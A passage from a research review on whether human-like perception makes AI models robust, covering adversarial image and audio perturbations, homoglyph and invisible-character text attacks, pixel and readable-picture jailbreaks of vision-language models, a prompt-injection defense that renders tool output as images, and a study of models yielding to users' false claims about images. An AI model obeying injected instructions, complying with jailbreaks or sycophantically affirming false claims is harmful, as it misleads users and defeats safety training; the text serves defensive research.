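Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, explain why agreeing with people about similarity might help a network learn. They imagine two agents who know the same set of objects. One of them sees a new object and can describe it only by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the cat than to the truck?" If the two disagree on a share p of such comparisons, the listener gets a message in which that share of the answers is wrong. Information theory gives the usable content of each answer:

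usable bits per answer = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With no disagreement, each answer carries one bit of information. At p = 0.1 it carries 0.53 bits, so the listener needs almost twice as many answers, and at p = 0.5 it carries none. Above p = 0.5, the information per answer rises again, because a listener who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them. The theory therefore predicts that networks with moderate alignment will need the most examples to learn something new.

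The researchers compared 491 networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments and found this U-shaped pattern. The most aligned networks were also more accurate on ImageNet-A, sketches and other renditions, even after the researchers corrected for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. These are correlations across existing networks, and this study didn't test deliberate attacks either.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that the theory extends to adversarial examples, which they treat as inputs chosen to maximize disagreement between a model and a person. But p is an average over randomly chosen images, and a low average doesn't limit the worst case. A network could agree with people about almost every ordinary photograph and still misjudge a slightly altered copy of each one. That may be why, across many models, behavioral measures of human likeness correlate only weakly with robustness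 to attack.

### Teaching a network where to look

Similarity judgments don't show which part of a picture a person relied on. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) gets this information from a game called ClickMe. A player marks the parts of a picture that seem most important for recognizing the object, and a neural network tries to identify the object from those parts, shown on a blank canvas. Pixels that players mark more often count as more important. The resulting maps cover 196,499 ImageNet pictures and tend to highlight features such as animals' faces and cars' wheels.

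A network's gradient shows how strongly its output depends on each pixel, so it provides a comparable map. Fel and colleagues compared the two kinds of map for 84 networks. Among the more accurate networks, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. The network that best matched people reached 38% of the agreement between groups of people, while the most accurate network reached 22%. Half the networks matched people no better than one average map, concentrated near the center and used for every picture.

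To improve the match, the researchers introduced the neural harmonizer, which adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch between gradient map and human map

The method measures the mismatch between the maps at several levels of blur, so they don't have to agree pixel by pixel. Before each comparison, it rescales both maps to the same average and spread, then ignores the below-average areas. Training therefore controls where the gradient is strongest but not its overall size, and that size helps determine how large an attack must be to succeed. The loss doesn't guarantee any robustness, so researchers have to test for it by attacking the model.

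### Measuring the size and location of attacks

In *Adversarial Alignment* (2023), Linsley, Feng and colleagues attacked 283 networks, 14 of them harmonized, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify it. Every attack succeeded, so the study compares the attacks instead of robust accuracy.

Its first measure, perturbation tolerance, is the average combined size of these smallest changes. The second, adversarial alignment, is the rank correlation between the perturbation and the ClickMe map. A score near 1 means the perturbation is concentrated on the features people use, and a negative score means it falls mostly outside them.

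It generally took larger changes to fool more accurate networks (the correlation between accuracy and tolerance was 0.70), but those changes fell less on the features people use (the correlation between accuracy and alignment was −0.53). EVA, a large vision transformer with the study's highest accuracy (89.6%), had an alignment of −0.15, and attacks on it mainly altered the background. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 79.0% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38.

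EVA's tolerance was close to that of adversarially trained ResNet-50s, although it had no defense and was about 22% more accurate. This result probably overstates EVA's tolerance. The attack used only three steps of PGD, and a weak attack makes the change needed to fool a network seem larger than it is. EVA also takes pictures 336 pixels wide, where the same change to each pixel produces an overall change 1.5 times larger than in a picture of the usual 224 pixels. Linsley and colleagues retested 100 of the networks with a slower, stronger attack, and the new tolerance scores correlated at 0.71 with the originals. This supports the rough ranking of the networks, but not the sizes of the changes.

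### What harmonizing changed

Harmonizing improved both measures. The harmonized ResNet-50 had an average tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, and was 14% more accurate on ordinary images. The search covered budgets only up to 10, so the scale of these tolerances is unclear and they are useful only for comparisons within the study. Attacks on harmonized networks also followed the human maps more closely than attacks on any other network did. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture almost untouched.

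The improvement in alignment is almost automatic because training pushes the gradient toward the ClickMe maps, the attack follows the gradient, and the score compares the attack with ClickMe maps of other pictures. The higher tolerance is more informative because the loss doesn't require it. But it was measured with the same three-step attack, and Linsley and colleagues did not report accuracy at a standard perturbation budget or under AutoAttack.

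It is also uncertain whether the human content of the maps made the difference. The researchers trained some control networks with the same procedure but without the maps, which helps rule out the procedure as the cause. They did not train a network toward a non-human map, such as a generic blob in the center of every picture. That missing control matters because Ganz, Kawar and Elad improved robustness even by pointing gradients toward an arbitrary picture of each class.

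### Why it helps to make attacks visible

A successful attack may be of little use if people notice it. Someone who alters a picture to get it past both a classifier and a human reviewer needs a change that the reviewer will miss. If the smallest change that fools the classifier is plainly visible, the reviewer has a chance to reject the picture or inspect it more closely. Speech researchers have tried a similar defense that forces attackers to make changes people can hear.

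Forcing attackers to use larger disturbances may not be enough, because, as Linsley and colleagues point out, people may dismiss a large disturbance in the background as ordinary image noise. If the attack has to obscure a monkey's face, people will also have trouble recognizing the monkey. The model still gives the wrong answer, but the attacker can no longer exploit a difference between model and human perception.

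This works only if the change is both large and in the right place. A perturbation confined to the face but too faint to see would fool the model without affecting people. Linsley and colleagues did not show the attacked pictures to people, so it isn't known how often viewers would notice the changes or misidentify the object. Visibility also offers no protection when nobody looks at the input, as with a fully automatic upload filter, or when the attacker doesn't mind being noticed.

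### Costs in human data and accuracy

Both methods depend on large collections of human answers, which engineers can reuse. AligNet's teacher can judge new photographs without further human work. The importance maps have no such teacher yet and cover only ImageNet pictures, so Linsley and colleagues did not harmonize networks trained on other datasets. They suggest generating more maps automatically.

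Training on human judgments reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Fel and colleagues found that their harmonized networks were more accurate than versions trained only to classify. In the later study, giving the human maps ten times as much weight lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 75.4% in one network design and from 78.6% to 78.1% in another. AligNet improved learning from a single example in 32 of 40 tests and made no difference in the other eight.

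Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much more than harmonizing does, so even moderate protection from harmonizing could be worthwhile. Harmonized networks are easy to test with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 4/255 because they have no added noise or unusual components.

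## Limiting speech and text systems to what people hear and see

Forcing attackers to make noticeable changes may be easier with sound than with pictures, because hearing researchers have measured fairly precisely which sounds people can't hear. A speech recognizer can delete those sounds before it transcribes a recording. Text systems can do something similar by reading the shapes of letters instead of the codes computers store.

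### Deleting sounds that people cannot hear

People can hear a sound only above a certain strength, and this threshold is higher for very low and very high pitches. Other sounds raise the threshold further, an effect called auditory masking. A loud tone hides quieter tones of similar pitch, and for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterward it also hides weaker sounds at its own pitch. Attackers use masking to add noise that listeners don't notice but that makes a speech recognizer transcribe a sentence the attacker chose.

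Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, built a defense that uses the same effects. They modified Kaldi, an open-source speech recognizer, to divide each recording into a grid of short time slices and narrow frequency bands. The system then deletes every cell of the grid for which:

strength of the sound ≤ hearing threshold + Φ

The threshold comes from a model of hearing developed for audio compression, and Φ is a margin in decibels. At Φ = 0, the filter deletes only what the model classifies as inaudible. At Φ = 6, it also deletes some audible sounds, such as one 4 decibels above the threshold. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz, because speech lies mostly between about 300 and 5,000 Hz.

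The researchers then trained the recognizer from scratch on filtered speech, using about 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. They measured its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The ordinary system's error rate was 5.90% on clean speech. With both filters, the rate was 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14. Filtering adds almost no computing time.

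Retraining changed which sounds the system relied on. The ordinary recognizer's error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74% on filtered speech, so it had probably been using sounds that people can't hear. Some of the increase may have occurred because filtered speech was unfamiliar to it. The retrained system did about equally well on filtered and unfiltered speech, with error rates of 6.10% and 6.33%.

### An attacker who knows about the filters

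Eisenhofer and colleagues aim to make any successful attack plainly audible, rather than to stop every attack. They assume that the attacker may add unlimited noise, knows the whole system, and computes gradients through both filters. The attacker tried to make the system transcribe each of 50 recordings as the same short sentence, testing four step sizes per recording with up to 2,000 steps for each size.

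The table shows how many attacks succeeded and how strong the speech was compared with the added noise. At 0 decibels, speech and noise are equally strong. Each drop of 10 decibels means ten times as much noise energy.

| System and attack | Successes out of 50 | Speech relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, noise not hidden | 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, noise hidden by masking | 37 | 8.71 dB |
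| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | no successes |

The paper's main result is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 decibels more noise on average. This figure compares hidden attacks on ordinary Kaldi with attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 12, where only two succeeded. In those two, the noise typically had about 36 times as much energy as the speech. At Φ = 0, the setting that matches human hearing, every attack succeeded and the noise rose by only about 5 decibels.

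Φ = 0 gives little protection partly because the filter keeps or deletes whole cells. If the original speech in a cell is loud, the filter keeps the cell, along with any small change the attacker has made to it. People may not notice such a change, so a filter that removes inaudible sounds can still leave some inaudible perturbations in place.

Most of the protection therefore comes from deleting sounds that people can hear, so it is uncertain how much the model of human hearing contributes. A useful control would delete the same amount of sound using a simple loudness cutoff, with no masking.

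The low success rates at high settings may also overstate the system's robustness. The attack sets the gradient to zero in every deleted cell, so the gradient doesn't indicate whether making that cell louder would help, which is a form of gradient masking. Larger steps worked better against the filtered systems, which would make sense if small steps could not bring deleted cells back above the cutoff. An attack that uses a smoother version of the filter might succeed more often or with less noise. Eisenhofer and colleagues warn that other recordings or new attack methods might succeed at Φ = 14.

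The frequency filter did little to make attacks louder. When the researchers used it alone and narrowed the range to 300–3,000 Hz, 11 of 20 attacks still succeeded, with about as much noise as attacks on wider ranges.

### Would a listener notice?

The researchers recruited 355 people online to rate the sound quality of original recordings, attacked recordings and a deliberately noisy version. Listeners heard clear differences, and which version they heard explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech. The result also held for music and birdsong, and with either headphones or speakers.

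This confirms that the noise is audible, but the participants were comparing recordings and knew to listen for quality. Someone who hears a single noisy recording might blame a bad microphone. Listeners also didn't have to recognize the attacker's sentence in the noise. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe making that sentence recognizable as the eventual goal, because a listener would then know what the attacker wanted.

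### Newer speech models

Kaldi combines a neural network with an older statistical method, whereas many current systems use one large network. These networks handle everyday noise much better, but they don't necessarily resist attacks better. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer, remains highly vulnerable to adversarial audio.

Attackers can also still exploit masking. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) shows that perturbations masked by the original speech can make a program for cleaning up noisy speech produce entirely different words. Diffusion models that use random sampling resisted these attacks better, although randomness can also make an attack look weaker than it is.

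Filtering a current model's input without retraining the model is unlikely to be enough. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) notes that attackers can bypass audio cleaning by computing gradients through it, and that adversarial training is still the strongest tested defense.

### When identical letters have different codes

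Computers store each character as a number. The Latin letter "a" is number 97 in the Unicode standard, while a Cyrillic letter that looks the same is number 1072. Most language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If someone replaces one letter with a look-alike, the model may receive several unfamiliar tokens instead of one familiar word, while a person sees the same word. Researchers usually measure the strength of such an attack by the share of characters replaced.

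In *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), Eger, Şahin and colleagues compared people with the language systems of the time. Six people copied out sentences in which randomly chosen characters had been replaced with similar-looking ones. With 80% of characters replaced, they still recovered at least 93% of the text on average. But with 40% replaced, three programs that label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech fell below 60% of their normal accuracy. The largest drop on any task was 82%.

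Abuse filters had a similar weakness. Randomly replacing one character in ten, with no knowledge of the model, lowered the toxicity score of 24% of toxic comments. An attacker who altered only the offensive words would probably succeed more often, since at least 55% of the successful attacks had changed at least one such word.

### Giving a model the shapes of letters

To make the systems more like human readers, Eger and colleagues used visual character embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a character inside a model. Normally the model learns these numbers from text, so characters that look alike can have completely different embeddings. Eger and colleagues instead drew each character on a 24 × 24 pixel grid and used the 576 brightness values as its embedding, so characters that look alike have similar embeddings.

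The visual embeddings helped a program that converts spelling to pronunciation, but slightly reduced accuracy at labeling parts of speech. Training on altered text worked better than the embeddings alone, and using both worked best. When half the characters were replaced, training on altered text restored about 12% of normal accuracy on the part-of-speech task, and adding the visual embeddings raised this to about 20%. Training on random replacements helped less than training on look-alikes, which suggests that visual similarity helped beyond exposure to damaged text.

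The combination still performed much worse than human readers. With 90% of characters replaced, a program that groups words into phrases scored below 60% of its normal level. The researchers deliberately avoided attacking with the set of look-alike characters that the defense used, and they did not test an adaptive attack.

A simpler defense replaces each unusual character with the most similar ordinary letter before the model reads the text. In the same study, this almost completely reversed the easiest attack, which only added accents. It did worse than the combined method on harder replacements for every task except detecting toxic comments. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses a similar cleanup step in a detector of AI-generated text. The step works well when applied only to the text being checked, but cleaning the training data too removes altered examples that the detector could learn from.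 The cleanup takes almost no time, but a table of look-alikes can only correct the characters it lists.

### Reading text as a picture

A model can avoid character codes by reading text as an image. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (2021) reports that translation systems built this way approached or matched the performance of ordinary ones and were more robust to look-alike characters and shuffled letters. In *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022), a model trained on rendered text was more robust to most kinds of altered spelling than BERT, a standard text model.

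Later researchers extended the method to models that write text. In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on eight languages and compared it with both GPT-2, a text model from 2019, and a multilingual GPT-2 trained on the same data. The table shows the three models' accuracy on bAbI, a set of simple questions about where people in a short story are.

| Letters replaced | GPT-2 | Multilingual GPT-2 | MIXAR |
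|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 38.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% | 35.8% | 24.2% | 23.8% |
| 10% | 23.0% | 14.0% | 18.6% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

MIXAR loses accuracy more slowly at high attack levels, but it beats both text models only once 20% of letters are replaced. No model is useful at that level, judging by a baseline that always names the most common place. That baseline scores 18.8% on translated versions of the test and should score about the same in English.

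Reading pixels also worsened performance on unaltered text. The MIXAR model in the table has 477 million parameters, almost four times as many as either text model. A version closer to their size scored only 16.6% on unaltered questions. When asked to supply the last word of a passage, the larger MIXAR was right 13.4% of the time, compared with 32.6% for GPT-2.

MIXAR doesn't read much like a person, either. Hu and colleagues trained it on text drawn mainly in one typeface, and its accuracy fell sharply when they used an unfamiliar one, whereas people switch between typefaces easily. Training on many typefaces might help, but the model's current robustness depends on look-alike characters being nearly identical in the typefaces it knows.

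Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger advantage in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. With half the characters replaced, perplexity rose from 139 to 485 for their pixel model and from 269 to 79,457 for a text model. But they assumed that altered text would divide into the same tokens as the original. In practice it usually divides differently, so the pixel model's result is probably too favorable.

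Adapting an existing vision-language model takes less computing than training a pixel model from scratch. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) adapted Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model, to read its instructions as pictures. This cut the number of input tokens by more than three quarters and computing by 70.5%. Average accuracy on five tests was about the same as with ordinary text, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.9% to 52.5%.

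The picture-reading version lost less accuracy on MMLU than the original when the researchers used Eger and colleagues' simple look-alikes. Part of this advantage may come from its lower starting score. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The picture-reading version could therefore lose only 27.5 points before falling to chance, compared with 36.9 for the original.

Rendering text as images can also expose a text system to the weaknesses of image models. *When Vision Fails* (2023) describes attacks that add small accent marks to letters. People can still read the words, but the marks change enough pixels to fool models that read text from images. The attacks don't require access to the models' weights.

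### Current language models without visual reading

Large language models have become much better at handling altered text without seeing the letters. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every character of grade-school math problems. With one invisible character after each original character, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, and with three it was still 70.6%. Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one and to 2.2% with three. Within each model family, larger models handled the insertions better.

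When an invisible character was inserted after each character of the text, telling Qwen3-30B to remove the invisible characters raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%. Deleting them automatically would remove the problem completely, as would rendering the text as an image, where they wouldn't appear.

Look-alike letters can still cause errors. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular language models miss some look-alikes that people read easily, though they recognize many others. The large performance drops that Eger and colleagues measured in 2019 are therefore a poor guide to current models.

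### Messages that people would understand too

None of these filters can stop an attack whose meaning is clear to people. Eisenhofer and colleagues allow unlimited noise partly because an attacker can always replace a recording with the spoken command. A system limited to exactly what people hear and see would still receive that command intact, as it would a jailbreak written in ordinary words.

Rendering can help against some readable attacks, but for a different reason. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a document or web page, hoping an AI agent will read and obey them. *Render Before Reading* (2026) introduces Pictionary, a defense that turns all text returned by an agent's tools into pictures. The model can still read the attacker's instructions, but it is less likely to obey them because it learned in training to follow instructions given as text.

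Experiments by Xing and colleagues support this explanation. Before their training, Qwen2.5-VL scored only 32.3% on MMLU when the questions came as pictures, which they attribute to trouble following the instructions in images rather than reading them. Their training raised the score to 52.5%. Similar training could weaken Pictionary, because a model that follows instructions in pictures as well as it follows them in text may also obey an attacker's instructions in a picture.

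## Vision-language models, manipulation and jailbreaks

Jailbreaks can reach a vision-language model by two routes, and humanlike perception is likely to help against only one of them.

### Two routes to a jailbreak

Most open vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP, turns a picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted lists together with the user's text and generates an answer.

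One way to jailbreak a vision-language model is to change an image's pixels slightly so that the encoder's output pushes the language model toward complying with a harmful request. The method is the same as for attacking a classifier, except that the attacker's loss measures how likely the model is to write a chosen text. The image still looks like an ordinary photograph to a person, so a model that ignored every change people can't see would be immune to this attack.

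On the second route, the attacker states the request openly, in the prompt or as words and scenes in a picture. The model understands the request, as a person would, and whether it refuses depends on its safety training. Better perception might even help the attacker, because the model can't follow a request it doesn't understand.

Some attacks fall in between. An attacker may cover a picture in noise that people would notice but couldn't read, so they would see that something was wrong with the picture but not what the attacker wanted.

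### Robust CLIP

The image encoder is a natural place to block the first route, and many models share the same one. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's encoder so that small perturbations hardly change its output. For each training picture x, their method, called FARE, minimizes:

loss = largest value of ‖new(x + δ) − original(x)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

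Here original(x) is the unmodified encoder's output for the clean picture, and new(x + δ) is the output for the attacked picture from the encoder being trained. Ten steps of PGD find the perturbation δ that moves the output furthest from original(x), and training then moves it back toward original(x). The loss also keeps the new encoder close to the old one on clean pictures, so engineers can swap it into an existing vision-language model without retraining anything else. Training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computing needed to train CLIP.

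An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify adversarially altered ImageNet images correctly. This training also protected the encoder, but distorted its output for things outside ImageNet's categories. FARE uses no labels and avoids much of this distortion.

FARE is a form of adversarial training that uses no human data, such as brain recordings, similarity judgments or importance maps. It trains the model to respond to an altered picture as the original CLIP responds to the unaltered one. Like human vision, the resulting model ignores many tiny changes, but only because the researchers trained it on those changes directly.

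They tested the encoder mainly in LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Each score below is an average over two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model output an exact sentence, such as a false claim about vaccines.

| Image encoder | Clean score | Score under attack at 4/255 | Targeted attacks that succeeded at 4/255 |
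|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 2% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 0% |

The targeted attacks used 10,000 steps. The researchers found that attacks with 500 steps were much less successful, so a shorter test would have made the original model look safer than it is. Stopping targeted attacks is easier than keeping answers correct under attack. With the encoder trained at 4/255, the model never produced the attacker's sentence, but attacks that only tried to make the answer wrong still cut the score from 65.0 to 26.3.

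A robust encoder also helps against attackers who don't have access to the model. Pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo, another model built on CLIP, reduced LLaVA's caption score on one dataset from about 116 to 26. With the encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored about 109 on the same pictures.

Performance on clean inputs fell by 11 points on average, or about 15% of the original score. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, a larger proportional loss of about 26%. The model also made more mistakes about which objects were present, and its score on a test of this fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

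### What a robust encoder does for jailbreaks

Schlarmann and colleagues also ran a jailbreak attack against LLaVA and counted how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded.

| Change allowed to each pixel value | Original CLIP | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The first row shows that with an unaltered picture, the request alone was enough to make the model comply about a third of the time, with either encoder. At 16/255, the attack added 12 successes with the original encoder and two with the robust one. The robust encoder therefore removed most of the perturbation's effect, even though this budget is four times the one used in training.

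The test was small, and Schlarmann and colleagues call it preliminary. They warn that better jailbreak attacks might succeed more often.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) compared the routes more directly in *Robust-LLaVA*. They replaced CLIP with two encoders from Wang and colleagues' large-scale adversarial training, one with 632 million parameters and one with a billion, and retrained LLaVA's connecting network and language model to work with each.

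The pixel attack paired an altered picture with 1,200 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. The other test used pictures containing readable harmful text and harmful scenes.

| Image encoder | Toxic outputs under the pixel attack | Jailbreaks by readable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 503 | 62.4% |
| FARE | 299 | 55.9% |
| Sim-CLIP, a similar method | 422 | 55.8% |
| Robust encoder, 632 million parameters | 272 | 45.4% |
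| Robust encoder, 1 billion parameters | 137 | 48.1% |

The billion-parameter encoder cut toxic outputs by 73% but cut jailbreaks by readable pictures by only 23%. The pixel attack could change each value by up to 128/255, half the full range, so people would see the noise. This makes the attack one of the in-between cases, and the result doesn't measure protection against invisible changes. The main results also don't include a count for an unaltered picture, so some of the 137 toxic outputs may have come from the prompts alone.

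Robust encoders may have reduced the second kind of jailbreak because they are worse at reading text. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 44.1% with CLIP to about 25% with the two large encoders, and a model can't follow harmful words it can't read. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sim-CLIP read just as badly and blocked fewer of these attacks. Resistance to pixel attacks doesn't explain the reduction either. Under those attacks, the smaller of the two large encoders let through twice as many toxic outputs as the larger one, but it did slightly better against the second kind of jailbreak.

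Malik, Shamshad and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy by giving LLaVA both the billion-parameter encoder and ordinary CLIP. Performance on clean images returned to the level of CLIP alone. But under attack at 4/255, the caption score was 18, compared with 93 for the robust encoder alone, because attackers could exploit CLIP. A network that is only partly humanlike could fail in the same way.

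### Successors to Robust CLIP

FARE has to stay close to the original CLIP, which limits how robust it can become. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) drops this constraint and compares several encoders in retrained versions of LLaVA. The attacks used a perturbation size of 8/255. The attacked scores come from the strongest attack in the study, and the caption scores are not percentages.

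| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training on captioned web images, then on ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| Adversarial training on captioned web images only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

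The encoder in the last two rows is the same size as CLIP's, so a larger network doesn't explain its advantage. Skipping the final training stage on ImageNet also removed most of the loss in accuracy at reading text in pictures. One encoder scored 21.0% with the ImageNet stage and 42.3% without it, almost the same as CLIP's 42.9%. Much of the loss in performance that *Robust-LLaVA* had found seems to come from narrowing the encoder to ImageNet's categories rather than from robustness itself.

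The encoder has to be robust before the rest of the model can benefit from adversarial training. When the researchers adversarially trained a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder, its caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under attack was zero. The robust models wrote less toxic text at every attack strength the researchers tested, even though they had not been trained against jailbreaks.

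Malik, Naseer and Khan also tested a defense that needs less computation, which adds random noise to the picture before passing it to an ordinary model. This raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over the noise. But they say the protection does not extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers, and they recommend it only against attackers who don't know exactly how the user processes the picture.

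Other successors make smaller changes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses text to guide the adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports outperforming FARE by 1.8 points in caption score and 1.4 percentage points on question answering at a perturbation size of 8/255.

In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) propose a defense that leaves the model unchanged. It rewords the user's question, splits it into simpler ones and combines the answers. They argue that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and often fails against kinds of attack not used in the training. Rewording should help most when a perturbation works for only one question. It should help much less if the perturbation changes the encoder's output, because the model then answers every version of the question from the same false information.

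Newer open models still need such protection. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, found that changes of 4/255 or less can make models such as Qwen3-VL describe something other than what a picture shows.

### Brain alignment and giving in to pressure

None of these defenses trains a model to perceive more like humans, so they can't show whether doing so protects vision-language models. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*. They asked whether models with more brain-like image encoders are less sycophantic, meaning less likely to give in to a user who is wrong about what an image shows.

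They studied 12 open models with between 256 million and 10 billion parameters. To measure brain alignment, they passed photographs through each model's image encoder and used the output to predict the brain responses of eight people who had seen the same photographs. The recordings are from the Natural Scenes Dataset, the fMRI collection that Shao and colleagues used for brain guidance. A model's score is the average correlation between predicted and measured responses, calculated separately for six groups of brain regions.

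The pressure test used 6,400 prompts per model, or 76,800 in all. Each prompt paired a photograph with a false claim about it, such as that a clearly visible dog was not there or that there were more objects than the picture showed. If the model disagreed, a second message increased the pressure. Depending on the model, the false claim was eventually accepted on 3.7% to 99.5% of prompts.

Overall brain alignment did not predict this share (r = −0.255, p = 0.424), but closer alignment with the early visual areas V1–V3 seemed to predict a smaller one (r = −0.441, 95% interval −0.740 to −0.031). The correlation with V1–V3 alignment was strongest for claims that a visible object was absent (r = −0.597). Alignment with regions that respond to faces, bodies or words had almost no relationship to the share.

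Shah and colleagues suggest that an encoder that accurately represents edges and positions gives the language model stronger visual evidence, which is harder for a user to override. They had predicted an effect specifically in early visual cortex.

### How strong is the correlation?

Twelve models are very few for a correlation of this size. The standard test converts r into a t value for n models:

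t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = −0.441 × √10 / √(1 − 0.194) ≈ −1.55

With 12 models, this correlation has a p-value of about 0.15, meaning that if there were no relationship, roughly one in seven such studies would find a correlation at least this strong. Shah and colleagues report a one-tailed p-value of 0.071 from randomly shuffling the data, which is also above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The reported interval excludes zero because it comes from bootstrapping, which resamples the 12 models many times and can give intervals that are too narrow with so few data points. The textbook method gives an interval from about −0.81 to 0.18, which includes zero.

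The correlation stayed negative when the researchers left out any one model, which they treat as strong support. Any two of these subsets share ten of the 12 models, so the 12 results are far from independent. The correlations for two other groups of brain regions also stayed negative in this check, though they were only −0.244 and −0.178. Leaving out PaliGemma2, which had the lowest V1–V3 score and gave in most often, weakened the main correlation to −0.325.

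The result for absent objects has a p-value of 0.040, the only one below 0.05 among 30 combinations of brain region and type of claim. Chance alone would produce one or two on average if the tests were independent. The result meets neither the paper's own threshold of 0.0083 nor the threshold of 0.0017 from a standard correction for 30 tests.

### What the pressure test measures

The percentages may also reflect the models' answering habits more than their vision. All the claims are false, so a model that always answered "agree" would appear completely susceptible, and one that always answered "disagree" would appear perfectly resistant. SmolVLM-500M agreed with 0.0% of claims at first, while the smaller SmolVLM-256M agreed with 88.6%, although both use the same type of image encoder. Three other models, from two different families, agreed with exactly 80.7%. Differences in vision seem unlikely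 to explain these figures. Including true claims in the test would show which models were using the image.

The second message is also a problem for the explanation. On average, models that resisted the first message gave in to the second 55.4% of the time. The picture and the encoder were the same both times, so the change of answer must have come from the language model. Better visual evidence could still make a language model less likely to give in, but it was not enough for Qwen2-VL-2B, which had the highest V1–V3 score and gave in on 73.1% of prompts. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored slightly lower and gave in on 8.5%.

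The measure of early visual cortex is also rough. The group labeled V1–V3 includes V4, an intermediate area. The researchers averaged each encoder's output over all positions in the picture before predicting the brain responses, which discards much of the information about where things are. That spatial information is one of the main things V1–V3 represent and is central to the proposed explanation.

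Even a firm correlation would not show that making a model more brain-like helps it resist pressure, because no model in the study had been trained to match brain activity. Yielding to pressure also differs from a jailbreak, in which a model complies with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Here the model says something false about a photograph in response to a request it has no reason to refuse.

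### The experiment that would settle it

Whether human-aligned training reduces jailbreaks is unknown. None of the experiments on brain guidance, AligNet or the neural harmonizer included jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues knew of no earlier work linking brain-like vision to resistance to manipulation, and they list training toward V1–V3 as future work. A direct test would put an encoder trained on brain recordings or human judgments into a vision-language model and attempt jailbreaks by both routes. The control would be a second encoder with the same additional training but no human data.

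Adversarially trained encoders already block most of the effect of invisible perturbations, so a human-aligned encoder would have to compete with them. Brain guidance and similar methods have so far shown clear gains mainly against much smaller perturbations or on easier tasks. A human-aligned encoder would probably do little against readable requests, since almost half of the attacks with readable pictures still worked against even the best robust encoders.

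### How reliably do current models see?

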